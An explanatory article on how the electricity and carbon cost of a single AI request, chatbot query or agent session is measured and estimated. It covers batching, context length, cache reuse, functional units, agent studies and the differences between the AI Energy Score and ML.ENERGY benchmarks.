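# The energy and carbon cost of a single AI interaction: how it is measured, estimated and misestimated

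## How an AI request uses electricity

The energy cost of an AI interaction is the electricity a data centre uses to answer one request to an AI system, such as a question typed into a chatbot. Its carbon cost is the greenhouse gas emitted in generating that electricity, sometimes plus a share of the emissions from making the equipment. Both concern inference, which is running a trained model to produce an output. Training, the earlier computation that creates the model, is counted separately. Inference is often said to account for nearly 90% of the energy a model uses over its life, a figure that *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) traces to a report by Amazon Web Services.

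In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, the Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) point out that published energy figures for a single text query differ by more than a factor of ten. They say this is because some figures cover only the main chips while others include more equipment, and because many tests run on servers far less busy than those of a commercial service.

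### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and it is measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. Energy is power added up over time. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A 10-watt LED bulb uses 1 Wh in six minutes. The kilowatt-hour, the unit on household electricity bills, is 1,000 Wh.

Energy use depends on both how much power a chip draws and how long it runs, so a chip that draws more power can use less energy. A chip that draws 600 watts for two seconds uses 1,200 joules, while one that draws 300 watts for ten seconds uses 3,000. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* that an AI server's average power can fall while its energy use rises, if the work takes longer.

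### From question to answer

A text request arrives at a server, a computer with an ordinary host processor and usually several accelerators, the chips that do most of the model's computation. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs). The host processor first splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. English has about 1.33 tokens per word, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026), a study from a US national laboratory. A 75-word question is therefore about 100 tokens.

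The accelerators then process the whole input at once, a step called prefill. For each token, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to draw on that token when processing later ones. The server keeps them in the accelerators' memory as the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the entire text for each new token.

In the next stage, called decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token adds keys and values to the cache, and the model reads the enlarged cache to produce the next token. The host processor turns the tokens back into text and sends it to the user.

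*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found in tests on Nvidia's A100 chip that arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory speed limits decode. A rough calculation shows why. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training, also called weights) takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. To write one token for one user, the chip must fetch nearly all of them. An A100 can move about 2 terabytes a second, so this takes about 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token, some 16 billion operations, would take 0.05 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate of 312 trillion a second. During prefill, each weight the chip fetches serves hundreds or thousands of input tokens.

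A GPU still draws substantial power during decode, even though some of its arithmetic units are idle. *HAWK* (2026), a paper on splitting prefill and decode between different chips, reports measurements showing that GPU power does not closely follow computing efficiency from one stage to the other. A 300-token answer to a short question needs one pass through the model for the whole question and then roughly one pass for each token of the answer, so decode takes most of the energy. Oviedo and colleagues rely on this in their model, which fixes the input at 500 tokens and scales energy with the length of the output.

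### Why long inputs change the balance

That shortcut works for a chatbot question, but it works poorly for a 300-page document and fails for agents, systems in which a model works through a task in many steps and receives the accumulated history again at each step. Long inputs increase the energy used in both stages. In prefill, the model compares each token with the tokens before it, so part of the work grows with the square of the input length. In decode, the model has to read a larger cache for every new token.

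Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, measured how input length affects the energy use of a Mistral model, using inputs of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens. They fitted an equation for GPU energy with terms for input length, its square, output length and the product of the two lengths. For a 500-token answer, with the model serving one request at a time on two Nvidia H200 chips, the equation gives about 0.04 Wh for reading a 10,000-token input and 0.33 Wh for writing the answer. For a 200,000-token input, it gives 4.7 Wh and 1.1 Wh. Reading and writing use equal energy at about 58,000 input tokens. On a busy server, this point would probably come at a shorter input length, because sharing the chips among requests reduces the energy per request much more for writing than for reading.

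*The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) disagrees, concluding that on well-optimised software, input tokens use negligible energy compared with output tokens, even beyond 100,000 input tokens. Its timings make this hard to accept. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 5,000 trillion operations to read 112,000 tokens, which would take an A100 GPU at least 16 seconds at its peak rate, but the study recorded 3.5 seconds. The software had probably reused results stored during a warm-up run on the same text. The study's comparison run on unoptimised software took a plausible 25.5 seconds and used 2.1 Wh, about as much as that setup used to write 500 tokens.

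The amount by which decode energy rises with context length depends on the design of the model's attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens. In *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference*, Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026) measured decode alone for four small models on one A100 as the context grew from 128 to 1,800 tokens. Energy per output token rose by 17 to 18% in the two models with the older design, where every attention unit keeps its own keys and values, and by 3 to 4% in the two where units share them. The time per token barely changed in any of the four, so the extra energy came from higher power. These contexts are short by current standards, so the percentages can't be reliably extrapolated to 100,000 tokens.

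Reuse of the cache removes part of the cost. If a new request begins with text that the server has already processed, the server can keep the old keys and values and run prefill only on what is new. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, applied an energy formula to the median request in a record of GitHub Copilot's coding agent: 68,000 input tokens, 63,000 of them already in the cache, and 247 output tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model the formula gives these GPU figures:

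| Request | Energy | Compared with 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 input tokens | 0.04 Wh | 1 |
| 68,000 input tokens, no reuse | 0.50 Wh | 13 times |
| 68,000 input tokens, 63,000 reused | 0.19 Wh | 4.8 times |

With reuse, the server skips most of the prefill, but during decode it must still refer back to all 68,000 tokens to generate each new one. The figures are estimates from a formula that was fitted to much shorter requests and has no term for the square of the input length, so the figure in the middle row may well be too low.

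### Sharing a server

How many people share the server matters at least as much as the length of the text. Batching means processing many users' requests together on the same chips. Because decode spends its time fetching weights, a server that has fetched them for one user can apply them to thirty others at little extra cost. Niu and colleagues put this in a short formula for the data that the chip must read per output token:

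*data per token = (size of weights ÷ requests in the batch) + (cache per token of context × context length)*

The amount of weight data read per output token shrinks as the batch grows, because users share each read of the weights, but the amount of cache data does not, because each user has a separate context. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the weights are 16 gigabytes and the cache takes about 0.13 megabytes per token of context. One user with a 1,000-token context needs about 16.1 gigabytes of reading for every output token. In a batch of 32 such users, this drops to about 0.6 gigabytes per output token.

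The effect on energy is easiest to see with a whole server. Suppose one draws 7 kilowatts, about 70% of the 10.2-kilowatt maximum for a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which is the share that Oviedo and colleagues take as typical of busy inference servers. If it writes 60 tokens a second for a single user, a 300-token answer takes five seconds:

*7,000 watts × 5 seconds = 35,000 joules ≈ 9.7 Wh*

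Now let the same server write 6,000 tokens a second across many users. The answer's share of the server's time is 300 ÷ 6,000, or 0.05 seconds:

*7,000 watts × 0.05 seconds = 350 joules ≈ 0.1 Wh*

The hundredfold gap is too large, because a nearly idle server draws less than 7 kilowatts. In the power model from *The 1/W Law* (2026), fitted to measurements of the H100, the chip draws about 43% of its rated power at the lowest load and 86% at normal load. If the whole server followed that pattern, the lone user's answer would use about 4.9 Wh and the gap would be fiftyfold. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) also reports that average GPU power rises with batch size for two very large models.

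Measured gains are smaller still, mostly because experiments rarely compare one user with a full server. Chkir and colleagues cut decode energy per token by up to 87% with batches of only eight. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider set of models on current chips in *Where Do the Joules Go?* and found that larger batches can lower energy per token by a factor of three to five.

Batching saves less energy when texts are long. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found that, with ten-token outputs, a batch of 16 used 6.3 times less energy per token than a single request when the context was 512 tokens, but only 1.2 times less at about 4,000. Prefill makes up most of the work in such a long-context request, and a long prompt can fill the arithmetic units on its own. Memory also limits batch size,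 because every user's cache has to fit on the chips. In Chung and colleagues' tests of one 32-billion-parameter model, a single B200 chip could hold 512 ordinary conversations at once but only 128 requests that called for long written reasoning. The reasoning answers were 11 times as long and used 23 times the energy, 0.61 Wh against 0.03 Wh.

At quiet hours, a request may have no others to share the chip's power with. Providers keep models loaded around the clock so that users don't have to wait for them to start, and the chips draw power the whole time. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) found that keeping the GPU's software session open adds 26 to 67 watts per chip, even with no request running. Anyone calculating a per-request figure has to choose whether to include a share of this idle energy, and published figures differ on it.

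### The rest of the building

*Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), a study of the energy used when people thank a chatbot, found that the GPU uses by far the most energy within the server in both prefill and decode, while the host processor and its memory add little. The host's share may be larger for agents. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) explains that the host processor must split an agent's entire history into tokens again at every step, even when over 95% of the input then comes from the cache.

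Outside the server, electricity also goes to network equipment, cooling, and power supplies, which lose some of it as heat. Chung and colleagues cite a range of 50 to 70% for the accelerators' share of a data centre's power. At that share, a figure for the GPUs alone would have to be multiplied by 1.4 to 2 to cover the whole data centre.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures the last part of that overhead. It is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and power supply use 0.2 Wh for every watt-hour of computing. Oviedo and colleagues assume 1.05 to 1.40 for large operators, which would raise the busy server's 0.1 Wh to between 0.105 and 0.14 Wh.

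Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, measured in grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, a request that uses 0.1 Wh causes 0.04 grams of emissions. Carbon intensity varies by place and hour, and accounting rules differ on which value a company may use.

### What an outsider can see

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machine and read the chip's power sensor. A closed model is available only through its provider. Developers who use the provider's API can see the input and output token counts and the response time, but Krupp and colleagues note that commercial services expose little else. Chat users usually don't see even the token counts. Only the provider knows the type and number of chips, their power draw, the batch size and the building's PUE. Large operators rarely disclose such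 data because they consider it commercially sensitive, according to Vercellino and colleagues.

If the 7-kilowatt server sends 60 tokens a second to each of a hundred users, it produces 6,000 tokens a second. Each user would see the answer arrive as fast as a lone user does, but the answer would take perhaps a fiftieth of the energy.

Outsiders can't meter the energy that closed models use, so they estimate it from proxies they can observe, including response time, token counts, spending and even the size of a web page. The choice of what to count can matter a great deal. In the coding-agent records behind *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), 94.75% of all tokens were text that the service reread from its cache, and 0.36% were output. An estimate that counted only output and the service's basic input count would have covered 0.38% of the tokens.

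## What counts as one interaction

A published energy figure is an amount of electricity divided by a number of prompts, API calls, tokens or something else. Carbon accountants call the chosen unit the functional unit. Two analysts can agree on how much electricity a service uses and still publish figures that differ tenfold, because one divided by prompts and the other by API calls.

### One question, eight model calls

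Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web search what a train journey for four people costs. One small model checks the question for harmful content, and another chooses which large model should answer it, a step called routing. The large model reads the question and requests a web search. A third small model sorts the results by relevance. The large model reads the best ones and requests a calculation, but the calculator rejects the request as malformed, so the large model has to run again. It then writes the answer, and a fourth small model checks the text before the user sees it.

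That makes eight model calls for one question. Say the small models use 0.025 Wh each and the four runs of the large model use 0.1, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.3 Wh, for a total of 0.8 Wh and 16,000 tokens. The user had typed the wrong date, so getting the right fare takes a second prompt. A third prompt asks about the weather. If every prompt uses as much energy as the first, and a fifth of such fare enquiries end in a wrong answer, the functional units give these figures:

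| Functional unit | What the figure covers | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| API call | 0.8 Wh ÷ 8 calls | 0.1 Wh |
| Response | Only the call that writes the visible answer | 0.3 Wh |
| Prompt | All eight calls | 0.8 Wh |
| Completed task | The two prompts about the fare | 1.6 Wh |
| Correct answer | 1.6 Wh ÷ 80% success rate | 2 Wh |
| Conversation | All three prompts | 2.4 Wh |
| Million tokens | 0.8 Wh ÷ 16,000 tokens × 1 million | 50 Wh |

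The numbers are illustrative, and the first row assumes that a developer's own program makes each call separately. If the provider runs the searches and checks behind its API, one API call covers all eight.

*Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the measured energy use of a small Mistral model running as an agent on a logic problem. The agent failed twice and succeeded on the third attempt, using 21 model calls and 487 joules (0.14 Wh) in total. That is 23 joules per call. Counting only the successful attempt gives 159 joules, about a third of the energy used to get the answer. Retries add calls as well as energy, so the energy per call barely changes even when a service fails often.

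### A record of 1,138 prompts

The number of model calls behind a prompt varies most with agents. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed his own use in *The real energy use of agentic AI*, which appeared on Skeptical Science in August 2026. Over eight weeks that summer, he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These led to just over 14,000 model calls, about 12 per prompt, which processed 3.2 billion tokens.

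That is nearly 3 million tokens per prompt and about 230,000 per call. About 96% of the tokens were text the service reread from its cache, and about 0.4% were output.

Claude Code logs the tokens of every call, but simply adding them up overstates the total by a factor of about 2.2, because each response fills several lines of the log and every line repeats the count for the whole response. Hausfather also found that Claude, which he used for the analysis, had double-counted files that were stored in two places. He noticed only because the total looked too high.

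Anthropic publishes no energy figures per token, so Hausfather estimated energy use from token counts with three sets of published conversion factors. They came from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, the blogger Simon Couch, and a tool called claude-carbon, which infers energy from prices. Anthropic charges about a tenth as much for a cached token as for a fresh input token, so he assumed a cached token also uses about a tenth of the energy, with 1% and 25% as limits. His central estimate is 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh.

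The cached-token assumption alone produces that whole range. With Watershed's factors, his average day comes to 1.2 kilowatt-hours at 1%, 3.0 at 10% and 5.9 at 25%. Multiplying these by 56 days gives almost exactly his lower limit, central estimate and upper limit. The figures imply that cached tokens account for about two-thirds of the central estimate. The other two methods give totals inside the range, but this is weak support because both also put cached tokens at around 10%. If the factors are wrong, for example because of a wrong guess about the model's size, the true value could lie outside the range. Hausfather told Fast Company Middle East, in *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?*, that the link between price and energy is "certainly not perfect".

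The formula by Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues implies that a cached token took about a third as much energy as a fresh one in their coding-agent example. That ratio may be too high, but it suggests the true figure is above 1%.

Readers on the forum Lemmy objected that Hausfather is an extreme user, and he agrees. He reports that Couch's median session took 24 model calls and 592,000 tokens, while his own took more than a hundred calls and about 10 million tokens. The sessions used an estimated 41 Wh and 600 Wh respectively. Energy use per million tokens was similar, at about 69 and 60 Wh, so the gap comes from how much work each session involved.

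A forum reader also argued that the method doesn't account for batching and overstates energy by a factor of 4 to 20. Oviedo and colleagues give the same range for prominent public estimates that don't reflect how commercial services run. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether that range applies here. If it did, the 150 Wh estimate would fall to between 8 and 38 Wh, still at least 30 times the 0.24 Wh that Google reports for a median Gemini prompt.

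Hausfather's agent uses about 600 times as much energy as the chatbot per prompt, but less than a quarter as much per token. He puts a plain chat exchange at around a thousand tokens, so at 0.24 Wh per exchange the chatbot uses about 240 Wh per million tokens, against about 53 for the agent. The agent uses less per token because most of its tokens are read from the cache, which takes little energy. The choice of unit matters for corporate emissions accounts because Watershed recommends reporting emissions per million tokens, the unit companies already track to control costs.

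Estimates also depend on which tokens an analyst counts. Hausfather cites a calculator by the writer Andy Masley that puts a 100,000-token agent session at about 459 Wh, or 4,600 Wh per million tokens. Hausfather attributes the differences between published estimates to differences in use, but heavier use can't explain a roughly eightyfold gap in energy per token. Masley may be leaving out tokens that the agent rereads.

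### Agents in the laboratory

*The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Korean university KAIST, measured the GPU energy of agents directly. The agents used 62 to 137 times as much per query as a chatbot giving a single answer. The range covers two agent methods, each run with two sizes of Meta's open Llama 3.1 model. Reflexion makes an attempt, critiques it and tries again. LATS explores several lines of action as branches of a tree, and averaged 71 model calls per request. The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

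| Model and method | Correct answers | GPU energy per query | Multiple of single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, single answer | not tested | 0.32 Wh | 1 |
| 8 billion, LATS | 80% | 22.76 Wh | 72 |
| 8 billion, Reflexion | 38% | 41.53 Wh | 131 |
| 70 billion parameters, single answer | not tested | 2.55 Wh | 1 |
| 70 billion, LATS | 82% | 158.48 Wh | 62 |
| 70 billion, Reflexion | 67% | 348.41 Wh | 137 |

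The highest multiple comes from a poor method for the task. LATS on the small model answered more questions correctly than Reflexion on the large one and used a fifteenth of the energy. The researchers also chose the most accurate settings, where further gains took much more time. With Reflexion, an early 4% gain in accuracy added 8.7 seconds per question, while a later gain of the same size added 269.5 seconds. The single answers came from a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so the questions differed as well as the methods.

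More importantly, each agent had the chips to itself. A Wikipedia lookup took 1.2 seconds on average, and the GPU kept drawing power while the agent waited. On a commercial service, other users' requests would fill that time. Kim and colleagues also ran load tests with the small model and a simpler method, ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and using tools. Handling many HotpotQA requests at once raised the server's throughput 25-fold. At most, the server could complete 2.6 of these requests per second, 1.2 requests for an online shopping task, or 6.4 chatbot queries. If it draws similar power in all three cases, an agent request takes about 2.5 to 5 times the energy of a chatbot query. ReAct makes far fewer calls than LATS, so sharing the chips explains only part of the drop from 62 times.

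Tests on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips showed a similar pattern. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that an agent working through its requests one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server. Part of that gap comes from the agent's long context and would remain on a busy server.

Kim and colleagues multiplied their highest figure, 348.41 Wh, by Google's 13.7 billion daily searches and got nearly 200 gigawatts, close to half the average load on the US grid. Although they did not batch requests, they call their energy estimates conservative because they count only GPUs and because commercial models are larger. Counting the whole data centre would raise the figure by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but batching could lower it by much more. The Korea Times, in *Advanced AI uses 136.5 times more electricity than standard chatbots, study warns* (2026), gave 348.41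 Wh as the average for a complex agent request and did not mention the test or that requests were not batched.

The energy an agent uses relative to an ordinary query varies. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that long reasoning and agentic queries use more than ten times the energy of ordinary ones. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared a direct query with teams of up to four agents on software tasks. Energy use generally rose with the number of agents, but in a few cases a single agent used slightly less than the direct query.

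### Means and medians

Fast Company Middle East reported that Hausfather's "median prompt" used about 150 kilowatt-hours. The unit should be watt-hours, and the figure is a mean, his total energy use divided by his number of prompts. The median is the middle value when all the prompts are ranked by energy use. He got his multiple of 600 by dividing a mean for agents by a median for chatbots, so it probably exaggerates the gap between a typical agent prompt and a typical chatbot prompt.

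The two averages separate when a few requests use most of the energy. Suppose a service handles 90 chat questions at 0.3 Wh each, nine long reasoning answers at 4 Wh and one agent task at 150 Wh:

*27 + 36 + 150 = 213 Wh*

The mean is 2.13 Wh and the median is 0.3 Wh. Multiplying the median by 100 requests gives 30 Wh, about a seventh of the actual total of 213 Wh. If the agent task used 1,500 Wh instead, the total would rise to 1,563 Wh and the median would stay at 0.3 Wh. The median can describe a typical request, but only the mean gives the right total when multiplied by the number of requests.

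The first two values in this example are close to published estimates. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* reports that Oviedo and colleagues' model gives 0.31 Wh for a typical answer of 300 tokens and 3.91 Wh for one of 5,000.

The resources an agent uses vary widely from run to run. When Kim and colleagues let ReAct take more steps per question, accuracy and average response time levelled off, but the slowest 5% of requests kept getting slower. A few questions used up every step allowed, often without a correct answer. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites measurements in which the tokens used on one coding task varied up to 30-fold between runs, and others in which failed attempts took four times the resources of successful ones. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that leading models predict their own token use poorly before a task, so users can't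 rely on an agent's estimate.

### Standards and finished tasks

The main standard for software emissions requires a functional unit. It is the Software Carbon Intensity specification (SCI), which the Green Software Foundation, an industry body, developed and ISO (2024) published as an international standard. Scope3, an emissions-measurement company, gives its formula:

*SCI = ((E × I) + M) per R*

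The Software Carbon Intensity score adds the emissions from the electricity a service uses to the embodied emissions of its hardware, then divides the total by the number of functional units, such as API calls, users or transactions. Silva (2026) explains in *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI)* that the unit should suit the business. A service that emits 1 kilogram a day while handling 10,000 calls from 100 users scores 0.1 grams per call or 10 grams per user.

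The Green Software Foundation has since ratified a version for AI. Participants in its drafting workshops had to identify suitable functional units and debate whether to include training. The ratified version has two scores with different boundaries, one for the provider of an AI system and one for the consumer, according to the foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*. A company that uses someone else's model can therefore report separately from the company that runs it.

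An agent that splits the same work into twice as many calls halves its energy per call without saving any energy. Dividing by finished tasks avoids this, and Masthan Ali and colleagues suggest that energy per successful task may be more meaningful for agents than energy per token. Dividing by goals submitted, whether or not they are achieved, favors a model that answers quickly but wrongly. When Panigrahy and colleagues ranked models by energy per goal achieved instead of energy per goal submitted, the top model changed in 6 of 14 rankings.

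The paper also compared agents with single calls to the same model. Per successful goal, the agent used between 0.04 and 51 times as much energy as the single call. It used less in only 4 of 45 comparisons, all on a calculation that the agent passed to a calculator and the single call usually got wrong. An agent that uses ten times the energy per attempt can use less per successful goal only if the single call fails more than 90% of the time.

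These results depend on having a pass-or-fail check for every goal. For live services, Panigrahy and colleagues suggest signals such as passing software tests or a closed support ticket, and they report no energy per success where no check exists. But a company can close a ticket without solving the customer's problem, and an outsider reading its energy report couldn't tell. Counting the tasks an agent finishes can also overstate success. In one test of tool use, the model Granite 8B finished all 30 goals but passed none of the checks.

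Counting by task also requires deciding where one task ends and the next begins. Hausfather's prompts included large geospatial analyses and games he made with his daughter. His logs record exact numbers of prompts, calls and tokens, but he doesn't estimate how many tasks they completed. An average over such different tasks would be a poor estimate for any one of them.

Energy per successful task is a practical measure for coding work with automated tests, provided the operator publishes the tests. For most other uses, total energy reported with the number of prompts, model calls and tokens is more trustworthy, because an auditor can check those figures against server logs and bills.

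## Energy benchmarks on known hardware

The measured energy use of an open-weight model depends on the measuring instrument, how busy the machine is and how much text the model generates. Two well-known benchmarks have produced figures for the same model that differ sixfold.

### Running a benchmark

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 versions of open-weight models at the University of Oxford. Their procedure has the steps that most benchmarks share:

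1. Fix the model and its number format. Weights take two bytes each in the BF16 format and one byte in FP8.
2. Fix the chips and the serving software. The researchers used one version of vLLM, an open-source program that batches requests as they arrive, on machines ranging from a desktop GPU to a server with eight H100s.
3. Fix the prompts and the longest answer allowed. They used seven standard tests in areas such as mathematics and coding, with limits of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.
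4. Fix the load. They sent 1.5 times as many requests at once as the server would admit, so that a new one was always waiting.
5. Let the server warm up, then record its energy use. They discarded the first 10% and the last 15% of each run, when the batch was filling or emptying.
6. Divide the energy by the number of requests or tokens.

For the fifth step, software either reads the chip's running energy total before and after, or samples its power many times and adds up the readings over time.

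The division is awkward on a busy server because answers start and finish at different times. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, measure the energy per token while the batch is full and multiply it by the average length of an answer:

*energy per answer = (energy while full ÷ tokens written while full) × average tokens per answer*

Chung and colleagues later measured Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, at 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation on one B200 chip. Its answers averaged 627 tokens, so an average answer used about 95 joules, or 0.026 Wh.

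### Sensors and meters

Most recent Nvidia GPUs have a power sensor on the board. Programs read it through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), either directly or with the nvidia-smi command. Zeus, a software library that the ML.ENERGY team uses, and the open-source tool CodeCarbon both get their GPU readings this way. CodeCarbon also adds readings or estimates for the host processor and memory, and converts energy to carbon.

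Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, checked the built-in power sensors on more than 70 GPUs. Where they had physical access to the card, they compared the sensor's readings with those from a meter wired between the power supply and the GPU. Under a steady load, most sensors were accurate to within about 5%. Nvidia's documentation gives the accuracy as within 5 watts, but a 5% error on an H100 drawing 700 watts is 35 watts.

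Changing loads cause much larger errors. On the A100, the reading updates every 100 milliseconds but averages only the last 25, so 75% of the chip's activity goes unrecorded. Readings for one short program ranged from 80 to 200 watts. The H100's instantaneous reading has the same gap, though its default reading averages a full second. When the researchers ran nine programs once each without correcting the readings, the energy figures were off by 39% on average. They cut the error to about 5% by repeating each program for several seconds, adding short delays so that the readings covered different parts of it, and discarding data from the start of the run.

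A language-model benchmark usually runs for minutes and repeats similar steps thousands of times, so most of the timing error should average out. The remaining 5% comes from small differences between the resistors on individual cards, and correcting it requires an external meter. Comparing two models on one card is therefore safer than comparing two cards. Very short tests can still produce too few readings, and *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that researchers have had to lengthen them by several orders of magnitude to collect enough.

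A GPU sensor also leaves out the rest of the machine. For *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025), Fischer plugged a workstation with an Nvidia RTX 4090 into a household energy meter. Across 50 models, CodeCarbon's totals were consistently 20 to 30% below the meter's, so they must be multiplied by about 1.25 to 1.43 to match it. Much of the gap is probably electricity that CodeCarbon doesn't try to measure, such as losses in the power supply. The gap varies with the machine and the work. In two training experiments on one computing network, *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) found that CodeCarbon recorded 96% and 80% of the energy that a wattmeter did, while a similar tool, CarbonTracker, recorded 66% and 64%.

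Some estimates multiply the running time by the chip's rated power instead of using sensor readings. CodeCarbon also uses tables of rated power, and for an unlisted processor it assumes a constant such as 85 watts, according to *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026). When Fischer tried the rated-power method, the results ranged from 40% too low for large models to 40% too high for small ones. Part of the error came from the GPU rating he took from a widely used calculator, which listed the RTX 4090 at 300 watts, while Nvidia rates it at 450. With the right ratings, the method nearly always overstates GPU energy, because chips rarely draw their maximum power. In the 2025 tests by Chung and colleagues, it gave 4.1 times the measured energy for a small model on an H100.

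Researchers can measure a server's power use by attaching a laboratory meter to its power supplies, as *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes for a machine with four H100s. This covers every component in the server, but few people have the equipment or access to the server room.

Sensor coverage can change which machine looks more efficient. Yang and Armour compared the GB10, a desktop chip that combines a processor and a GPU, with the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. The GB10's GPU circuits used 0.61 times as much energy as the card. But the card's sensor also covers its memory, and when they included the GB10's memory and processor, the ratio rose to 1.03.

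### AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY

Two early measurements of large language models, both listed in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), differed in how busy the chips were. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues measured about 4 Wh per prompt for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, without batching. In 2023, Samsi and colleagues measured about 0.3 Wh per response for Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on heavily used chips. *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2024) compared many kinds of task. Newer models and chips have made these figures outdated, and many current figures come from two regularly updated leaderboards.

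AI Energy Score rates AI models by their energy use, like the energy label on a fridge. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce lead the project. Each model handles its queries one at a time on Nvidia H100 chips while CodeCarbon records the GPU energy. The project publishes the energy used per 1,000 queries and awards each model up to five stars. Its first leaderboard ranked 166 models across 10 tasks, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*.

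AI Energy Score's stars are relative, and ratings from different rounds aren't comparable, so the watt-hours are a better guide. On its leaderboard, Microsoft's Phi-4 has one star from February 2025 for using 28.7 Wh per 1,000 text queries. Google's Gemma 3 4B used more, 34.4 Wh, but has four stars from December 2025.

The ML.ENERGY Benchmark, from the University of Michigan, simulates a busy commercial service. It keeps the server fully loaded, tries many batch sizes and numbers of GPUs, and finds the setup that uses the least energy while meeting a chosen response time. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026) announced a third version in February with reasoning tasks and B200 chips. The accompanying study by Chung and colleagues covers 46 models in 1,858 configurations.

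In those configurations, the name of a chip is a poor guide to energy use. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b barely fits on one H100, leaving memory for a batch of only 64 requests. With two H100s, the batch can grow to 2,048, and the lowest achievable energy per token falls by 68%. On a single B200, which has more memory, the model already runs in large batches, and a second chip only adds overhead.

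### The sixfold gap for Llama 3.1 70B

Elsworth and colleagues plotted published results on one chart and found that two benchmarks disagreed widely on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. One implied about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour (1.72 Wh per prompt) and the other about 3,600 (0.28 Wh per prompt). The higher energy figure probably comes from AI Energy Score, because it doesn't batch requests, and the lower one from ML.ENERGY.

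Batching could account for the whole gap. Yang and Armour took seven configurations they had tested on a full server with eight H100s and reran them one request at a time. Energy per token rose by a factor of 6.6 on average (range 2.9 to 18.5), because the rate of token generation fell by a factor of 11 while power draw fell by a factor of only 1.5.

The measurement boundary can explain much less of the difference between the benchmarks. AI Energy Score counts only GPU energy. It suggests adding 30% for the processor and memory and assuming a PUE of 1.2, which together multiply the figure by 1.56. MIT Technology Review doubled ML.ENERGY's GPU figures to cover similar overheads. Including such an allowance for only one of the two benchmarks in the chart would change their ratio by at most a factor of two.

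Answer length may also play a part. AI Energy Score lists the smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 17.4 Wh per 1,000 queries, or 63 joules each. An H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it needs at least 4.8 milliseconds to fetch this model's 16 gigabytes of weights for each token. At 300 watts, a plausible draw for a lightly loaded H100, that is 1.4 joules per token:

*63 joules ÷ 1.4 joules per token ≈ 45 tokens*

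The answers in that test can hardly be longer than a couple of sentences. The 70-billion-parameter model is nine times as large, but its figure of 1.72 Wh is a hundred times as high. If both figures come from AI Energy Score, the larger model must have written much longer answers or run on a far less efficient setup. Batching is still the most likely main cause of the sixfold gap, but working out how much each factor contributed would require the answer lengths and chip counts from both tests.

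### Comparability against realism

Running one request at a time leaves few settings to tune, so another laboratory with the same chip can repeat the test, and developers cannot improve a model's score by choosing a favorable batch size. The setup also resembles one person running a model on their own computer. Hugging Face acknowledges that batching and quantization (storing weights in fewer bits) make models more efficient in practice.

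Chung and colleagues, of the ML.ENERGY team, argue that benchmarks should resemble commercial services because their figures end up in energy forecasts and policy. They criticise AI Energy Score, saying that an underused GPU inflates its energy figures and makes them unrepresentative. Their own lowest-energy figures understate the energy use of real services because they describe a server that is always full and set up as efficiently as possible. Real services have quiet hours and often need to respond faster than that setup allows.

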